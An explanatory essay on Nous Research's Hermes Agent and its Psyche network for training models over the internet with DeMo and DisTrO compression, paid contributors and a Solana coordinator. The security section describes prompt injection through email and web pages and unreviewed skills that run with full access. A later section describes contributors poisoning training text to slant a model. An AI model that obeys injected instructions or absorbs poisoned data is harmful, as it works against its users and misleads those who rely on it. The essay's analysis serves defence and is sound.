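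The agent also keeps a memory of the user's projects and preferences, and it writes its own instructions for recurring work. If it works out, after several failures, how to turn a club's bank statements into monthly accounts, it saves the method as a "skill", a document that it loads the next time the job comes up. Skills use an open format that other agents can read, so users can take them to a competitor.

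Malhotra considers this the personal part of a personal agent. In Yang's account of their interview, Malhotra barely notices a change in the agent's personality when he swaps models, because it has gathered so much context about him. Users can also edit a file called soul.md to set the agent's character. Yang used his to tell the agent to be helpful, avoid flattery and respect his privacy in group chats.

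Users who keep their agent's memory still don't control the model. Someone who connects Hermes Agent to a closed model gets that developer's refusals, and sends the developer whatever memories the agent includes in the request. Quesnelle accuses large providers of "silent degradation", or quietly worsening the answers to some requests. According to TWiT, he recommends running smaller models locally, because he thinks they can handle most everyday work if the surrounding software is good enough. Users who need the strongest closed models can't take that advice, but they can switch providers without starting again.

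Rolnick made a more commercial case on TBPN in March 2026. He called Claude "extraordinarily capable" but said that many people balk at the price. According to TBPN Digest, he wanted to give people the agent, learn which jobs they needed it to do, and then post-train open models to do those jobs better. The hackathon was a way to discover those jobs. He advised newcomers to pick the task that took up most of their time and that they least wanted to do.

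Rolnick's case is compatible with Malhotra's, but a closed laboratory could answer Rolnick's by cutting its prices. That would not address Malhotra's case, because Anthropic would still control Claude even if access were cheaper. Learning from real use can also be hard to reconcile with privacy. Quesnelle promises that the software contains no hidden data collection, so Nous can't watch what people do with copies running on their own machines. It has to rely on what users volunteer through hackathons, suggestions and contributed code. These volunteers are likely to be more technical than the average customer, and a model trained around their requests may suit them best.

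### Guardrails and security

Hermes models' willingness to answer also helps people with harmful aims. Rolnick's general defence of access to information is one reply to this. Nous gave another with Hermes 3, that guardrails belong in the system around the model. Hermes Agent is such a system, and it gives a model the power to act that Teknium and colleagues said models lacked in 2024. Its guardrails mostly protect the person running it. Nous Research's *Security* lists the commands that trigger a warning, such as those that delete folders, erase databases or overwrite system settings. If a user wanted the agent to send a thousand fraudulent messages, it would seek approval from that same user. Any protection for the recipients has to come from the model, the messaging service or the law.

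Those guardrails do help users who want to avoid accidents. By default, a second model assesses each command that matches the list, approves low-risk ones, blocks dangerous ones and refers doubtful cases to the user. If the user doesn't reply within five minutes, the agent doesn't run the command. Users can turn these checks off, but a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, stay blocked.

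Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text written by strangers, who may include instructions meant for the model. This technique, called prompt injection, could let an outsider instruct the agent. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* says, "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." It treats the approval checks as a way to catch mistakes, and tells people who let the agent read untrusted material to run the whole program inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the program can access.

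The default setup runs commands directly on the user's machine. Under the policy, Nous doesn't support connecting an email account to an agent with this setup, even though email and web browsing are among the agent's advertised uses. Nous also treats everyone with permission to use a given agent as equally trusted, so colleagues who need different powers have to run separate copies.

Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* is more reassuring, telling users that "the defaults already do most of the work". That is reasonable advice about accidents but poor advice about attacks. Nous can fairly reply that it also supplies the stronger protections, including a ready-made container and support for Nvidia's sandboxing software, and lets the machine's owner choose. This fits its view that users should be in charge, but it asks a lot of them. Nous invites people on its launch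 page to install skills from community collections with a single command, but tells them in its security policy to read a skill's code first, because the code can run with the agent's full access. Few of the non-technical customers Nous hopes to win could review that code.

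## Training over the internet with DisTrO, Psyche and a blockchain

Hermes depends on other companies' base models because pre-training normally takes a large data centre, which few organisations can afford. In his talk at Accelerate, Rolnick presented Psyche as a solution. It is a network that lets computers in different places train one model together.

### Why training usually happens in one building

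Developers usually train a large model on many processors (GPUs) at once. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The GPUs average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start on the next batch. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the GPUs exchange gradients several times a second.

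A gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters. Psyche's first large model was to have 40 billion parameters, so at two bytes per number its gradient takes up 80 GB. Sending that once over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 6,400 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, and training takes many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections. Data centres avoid the problem with special cables. The fastest Nvidia links carry up to 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency firm, and would send the 80 GB in under a twentieth of a second.

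### How DeMo and DisTrO shrink the exchange

Nous's approach is to send much less. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, start from momentum, a running average of past gradients that many training methods use to smooth out noise. Normally every machine has the same momentum. With DeMo (decoupled momentum optimization), each machine keeps its own and shares only the largest parts of it. At each step, machine *i* does the following:

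1. It adds its new gradient *G*ᵢ to its momentum: *M*ᵢ ← β*M*ᵢ + (1 − β)*G*ᵢ
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of waves and picks the *k* strongest: *Q*ᵢ = top-*k*(DCT(*M*ᵢ))
3. It subtracts some of what it is about to send, and keeps the rest: *M*ᵢ ← *M*ᵢ − α DCT⁻¹(*Q*ᵢ)
4. It exchanges *Q*ᵢ with the other machines, averages all the results and turns the average back into ordinary numbers: *A* = DCT⁻¹(average of all *Q*ᵢ)
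5. It updates the model's parameters *X*: *X* ← *X* − η(sign(*A*) + λ*X*)

Here β sets how long old gradients influence the momentum, α how much of the sent material the machine removes, η the size of each update, and λ a slight pull of the parameters towards zero. DCT is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress photographs. JPEG always discards more of the fine detail, whereas DeMo picks the strongest waves, whether they carry fine or coarse detail.

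The third step, subtracting what was sent, keeps the method from permanently losing information. Suppose three waves have strengths 9, 4 and 3, and the machine may send only one, so it sends the 9. If later batches keep pushing the second wave in the same direction, it grows until it is the strongest and the machine sends it too. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the machines kept sending nearly the same waves and the model learned less. Subtracting a fifth of what was sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

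They tested DeMo by training models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The smaller model matched one trained with AdamW, a standard method, while each GPU sent 7.5 MB per step instead of 637 MB, or 85 times less data. For the larger model, sending 44 times less data did not lower scores on three standard tests. These comparisons used recommended settings for AdamW. In a further test on the small model with carefully tuned settings, AdamW learned more than DeMo in the same number of steps, so DeMo may need some extra computation in exchange for sending less data.

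DisTrO is the family of methods Nous built on DeMo. Rolnick co-wrote *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) with five others, so he was working on distributed training at Nous by August 2024, nine months before his talk.

### Rolnick's 4,000-fold reduction

Rolnick told the audience that Psyche had cut the necessary communication by a factor of 4,000. Neither the DeMo paper nor the DisTrO report contains a measurement that high. In the DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues measured an 857-fold reduction on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They thought reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times were possible in pre-training and up to 10,000 times in post-training. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 without specifying the models.

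The 4,000 figure may come from DeMo's design. Each block is 64 by 64 numbers, or 4,096, so a machine that sends one wave per block sends 4,096 times fewer numbers. But it must also send each wave's position. When Peng and colleagues tried this setting on the larger model, the amount of data fell about 700-fold, and the model did slightly worse on one of the three tests. Nous later found that Psyche could send only each wave's sign, plus or minus, which compresses the results more than threefold again. Together, the two savings could bring the total reduction above 2,000-fold, if they combine without harming the model.

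For a 40-billion-parameter model, the different factors would give these results, assuming that savings measured on small models carry over to a large one:

| Reduction | Basis | Data to send per step | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | full 16-bit gradient | 80 GB | 6,400 seconds |
| 44-fold | DeMo, measured at 1 billion parameters | 1.8 GB | 145 seconds |
| 857-fold | DisTrO, measured at 1.2 billion parameters | 93 MB | 7.5 seconds |
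| 4,000-fold | Rolnick's talk | 20 MB | 1.6 seconds |

Even the 857-fold saving would make training over the internet practical, so Rolnick's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The table leaves out a larger problem: every machine must also receive everyone else's results. In a run with 24 machines, each would download 20 MB from each of 23 others, which would take 37 seconds instead of 1.6. Ordinary training has less of this problem because the software adds gradients together on the way. The 857-fold figure leaves out this step and is based on each of 32 GPUs receiving a full 2.4 GB gradient from all 31 others without DisTrO, or 74.4 GB. With the usual software, each would receive under 5 GB, and DisTrO's saving on downloads would be roughly 50-fold. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in the DeMo paper that downloads grow with the number of machines, and say they designed the method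 mainly for a small number of computing centres.

Rolnick also said that two computers on opposite sides of the world are now "just as good as two nodes in the same room". That can be true when each step of calculation takes longer than exchanging the results, because Psyche lets a machine start its next batch while results from the last one are still arriving. It is less likely to be true for thousands of home computers. DisTrO doesn't reduce the memory a machine needs. A 40-billion-parameter model fills 80 GB before counting the extra memory used in training, and Nous expected contributors to Psyche's first large run to use servers with several data-centre GPUs.

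### A round of training on Psyche

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how the network organises the work. A program called the coordinator runs on the Solana blockchain and keeps the participants in step. A round then goes as follows:

1. **Joining.** The coordinator waits until enough machines have connected. Newcomers download the current model from Hugging Face, or in pieces from machines that already have it.
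2. **Data assignment.** The coordinator supplies a random number that determines which part of the training text each machine will use.
3. **Training.** Each machine processes its text and compresses the result with DisTrO.
4. **Exchange.** The machines announce their results and download one another's directly. Each result changes the model two steps later, which gives it time to arrive.
5. **Witnessing.** A few machines, chosen at random, report to the coordinator whose results they received. They use a Bloom filter, a compact list that sometimes includes a result that never arrived but never omits one that did.
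6. **Checkpointing.** After a set number of steps, such as 500, some of the machines save the model. Others can leave at this point, and new ones can join.

If a machine drops out during a round, the others report it, and the coordinator removes it and has its text processed again. Rolnick said that Nous published a saved copy of the model every day, which he called "true open science". This is an advantage over closed laboratories because outsiders can study how the model changes during pre-training instead of just the finished version.

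Solana stores a small part of the run's data, including the participants, the state of the run, the random numbers and the witnesses' reports. Galaxy Research adds that machines also submit a hash of each result, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the result afterwards. The model, the training text and the results travel outside the blockchain. Psyche can also run without a blockchain, so any argument for using Solana has to show what it adds to the training.

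### Paying contributors and stopping saboteurs

Malhotra told Schwartz that a blockchain would give Nous a way to pay for idle computers and would deter people who want to spoil the model. At Accelerate, Rolnick proposed using Solana to log work and pay for it, and cited Bitcoin as proof that a decentralized network can attract enormous resources.

Under Nous's plan, the coordinator would award points for verified work, and contributors would exchange them for tokens held by another program on Solana. Nous had not used this system in any training run when Galaxy Research described it in 2025, and the token had not launched by July 2026. Nous screened the companies and people who supplied computers to Psyche's test network, but promised to open it to everyone over time. Galaxy Research still counted Nous among the projects that chose their participants. It named a competitor, Templar, as the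 only project that both let anyone join and paid them, so doing both can work in principle.

The argument about sabotage is weaker. Malhotra relied on Byzantine fault tolerance, the property that lets a blockchain keep working when some of its computers fail or cheat. This protects Solana's record of who submitted a result, but doesn't prevent the result from being harmful. Psyche's witnesses confirm that results arrived, and a hash confirms that nobody has changed them since, but neither test shows whether the training was honest. A contributor could do the calculations correctly on text they had altered, for example to teach the model a political slant.

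To catch this, another machine has to repeat the work and compare the answers. Even honest machines get slightly different answers because they round numbers differently, and DisTrO adds more variation. Nous therefore measures how much the components chosen in two results overlap, how large the total difference is, and how many positions disagree. Too strict a limit on these differences would penalize honest contributors, while too loose a limit would let an attacker shift the model a little at every step. Nous Research called practical verification "still an open problem" and said that only experiments could show how much influence such an attacker would have. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, an announcement by LambdaClass, which is helping to build Psyche, also describes the similarity measures as under exploration.

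Without reliable verification, payment could make the problem worse by giving people a reason to fake work. Prime Intellect, another company in the field, has tried making contributors put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat, though only with test tokens that had no real value. A deposit deters only cheating that the network can detect. For now, Psyche's best protection is that Nous knows who takes part, a kind of central control that the network is supposed to make unnecessary.

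### What Psyche has trained

Rolnick's main example was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous began pre-training on Psyche in 2025. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens of web pages and code, chosen to represent human writing broadly rather than to raise test scores. According to Galaxy Research, the run went fairly smoothly apart from a few sudden rises in the model's error rate. In response, Nous returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and added a safeguard that skips abnormal updates.

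The run ended far short of its target. The last saved copy listed by the Psyche Foundation, which publishes the network's models, dates from 14 August 2025. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever and announces a move "from provability to performance", but gives no total for the tokens processed. Epoch AI puts the three largest runs of this kind, including Consilience, at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ calculations. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so even the top of that range corresponds to roughly 2.5 trillion tokens, an eighth of the planned total.

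Consilience showed that computers connected by the internet can pre-train a fairly large model for months, but it did not produce a finished base model that Nous could use for Hermes. Nous turned to post-training a model from ByteDance and to smaller experiments, in which it trained 4-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text to find a better training recipe.

That model became Hermes 4.3, which provides the better evidence on quality. Nous post-trained it twice, once on Psyche and once conventionally. The Psyche run used 24 nodes in various data centres and processed an average of 144,000 tokens a second. Nous Research reported that the exchange of results never delayed training, and that the Psyche version did better than the conventionally trained one on a set of tests. One pair of runs can't show that DisTrO improves a model, since chance could explain the difference, but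 it is good evidence that DisTrO did no serious harm. Nous released both versions, so others can repeat the comparison.

The Hermes 4.3 run was post-training, however, and pre-training is a much bigger job. At 144,000 tokens a second, training on the 20 trillion tokens planned for Consilience would take about 4.4 years. Using more machines could shorten that, but each machine would then have more results to download.

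It is unclear whether Psyche was still training models in late 2026. At the end of January 2026, the latest Psyche announcement on Nous Research's forum was nearly four months old. A forum category for people offering computing power dates from 5 February, which suggests the company had not given up on the network. Nous may have renamed the project, since Openflows' *Psyche Distributed Training Network* links to the code under the name "nousnet". In November 2026, Nous was still building on other companies' pre-training. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a model that the company made by post-training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values".

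### Could idle chips have trained DeepSeek's R1?

Solana Compass credits Rolnick with a more ambitious claim, that about 8,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were idle on decentralized networks and could train a model like DeepSeek's R1 in about 500 hours. That comes to 4 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek has reported using about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate at roughly the same speed, to train V3, and turning V3 into R1 added about 5%. Rolnick's total is about a third more than DeepSeek used.

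DeepSeek's chips, however, sat together in one cluster. V3's parameters take up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, more than the memory of a standard server with eight H200s, so every copy of the model would need several servers with fast cables between them. Idle chips scattered singly or in groups of eight couldn't train it with DisTrO alone. Spreading the work also makes learning less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that with DiLoCo, a rival method from Google DeepMind, going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If efficiency kept falling at the same rate, 1,000 machines would need nearly four times as much computing as a single cluster, and the 4 million hours would run out well before training finished. DisTrO may do better than DiLoCo, but nobody has published a test of it at that scale.

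### The gap in computing power

Rolnick argued that open developers working together could outpace the large laboratories. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computing power as the largest models overall, such as xAI's Grok 4. Templar, the biggest active network Epoch found, had about one three-hundredth of the capacity of a leading data centre.

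The networks are growing faster than the leading models, about 20-fold a year compared with 5-fold. Epoch AI calculated that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held, but it doubts the rates will hold. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, had enough capacity at its peak to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Bitcoin is a more encouraging example for Rolnick. About $30 billion of equipment supports it, and a similar sum could buy enough AI chips to train a model at the 2025 frontier. But Bitcoin attracted that equipment by paying its owners reliably for years, and Psyche had yet to pay anyone. Epoch AI concluded that the networks probably won't match the leading laboratories this decade.

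Nous's methods are also public, so the laboratories can use them to connect their own data centres. Better compression helps everyone who trains models in more than one place, especially those who already own the most chips.

Nous could reply that it doesn't need to match the laboratories. Finishing a model of Consilience's size would free Hermes from depending on ByteDance or Alibaba, even if it were well behind the best closed models. Epoch AI thinks larger open models of this kind are likely, and expects more efficient training and better chips to keep them from falling too far behind. Psyche has a much better chance of achieving this more modest aim than of outpacing the laboratories.

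### Training without a single site

Governments that want to control the most powerful AI systems can start with the enormous data centres those systems need. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, explains that these sites are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. A regulator can inspect them or order them to stop. If thousands of people in dozens of countries could train an equally powerful model together, regulators would have no single site to inspect and perhaps no company to fine.

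Nous advertises this as an advantage, calling Psyche "censorship-resistant". The same property would protect a group training a model that nearly everyone agreed was dangerous. A government could not stop the training, and if the weights were open, it could not recall the model afterwards either.

So far the danger is mostly hypothetical. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute gap implies that networks like Psyche can't yet train the models that regulators worry about most. Psyche's own runs would also be fairly easy to regulate. A company in Texas organised them and screened the suppliers, and the machines for Hermes 4.3 were in data centres with identifiable owners. Solana also keeps a public record of each run. But Rolnick's plan requires Nous to solve verification, open the network to anyone and pay people enough to join, and those changes would make regulation much harder.
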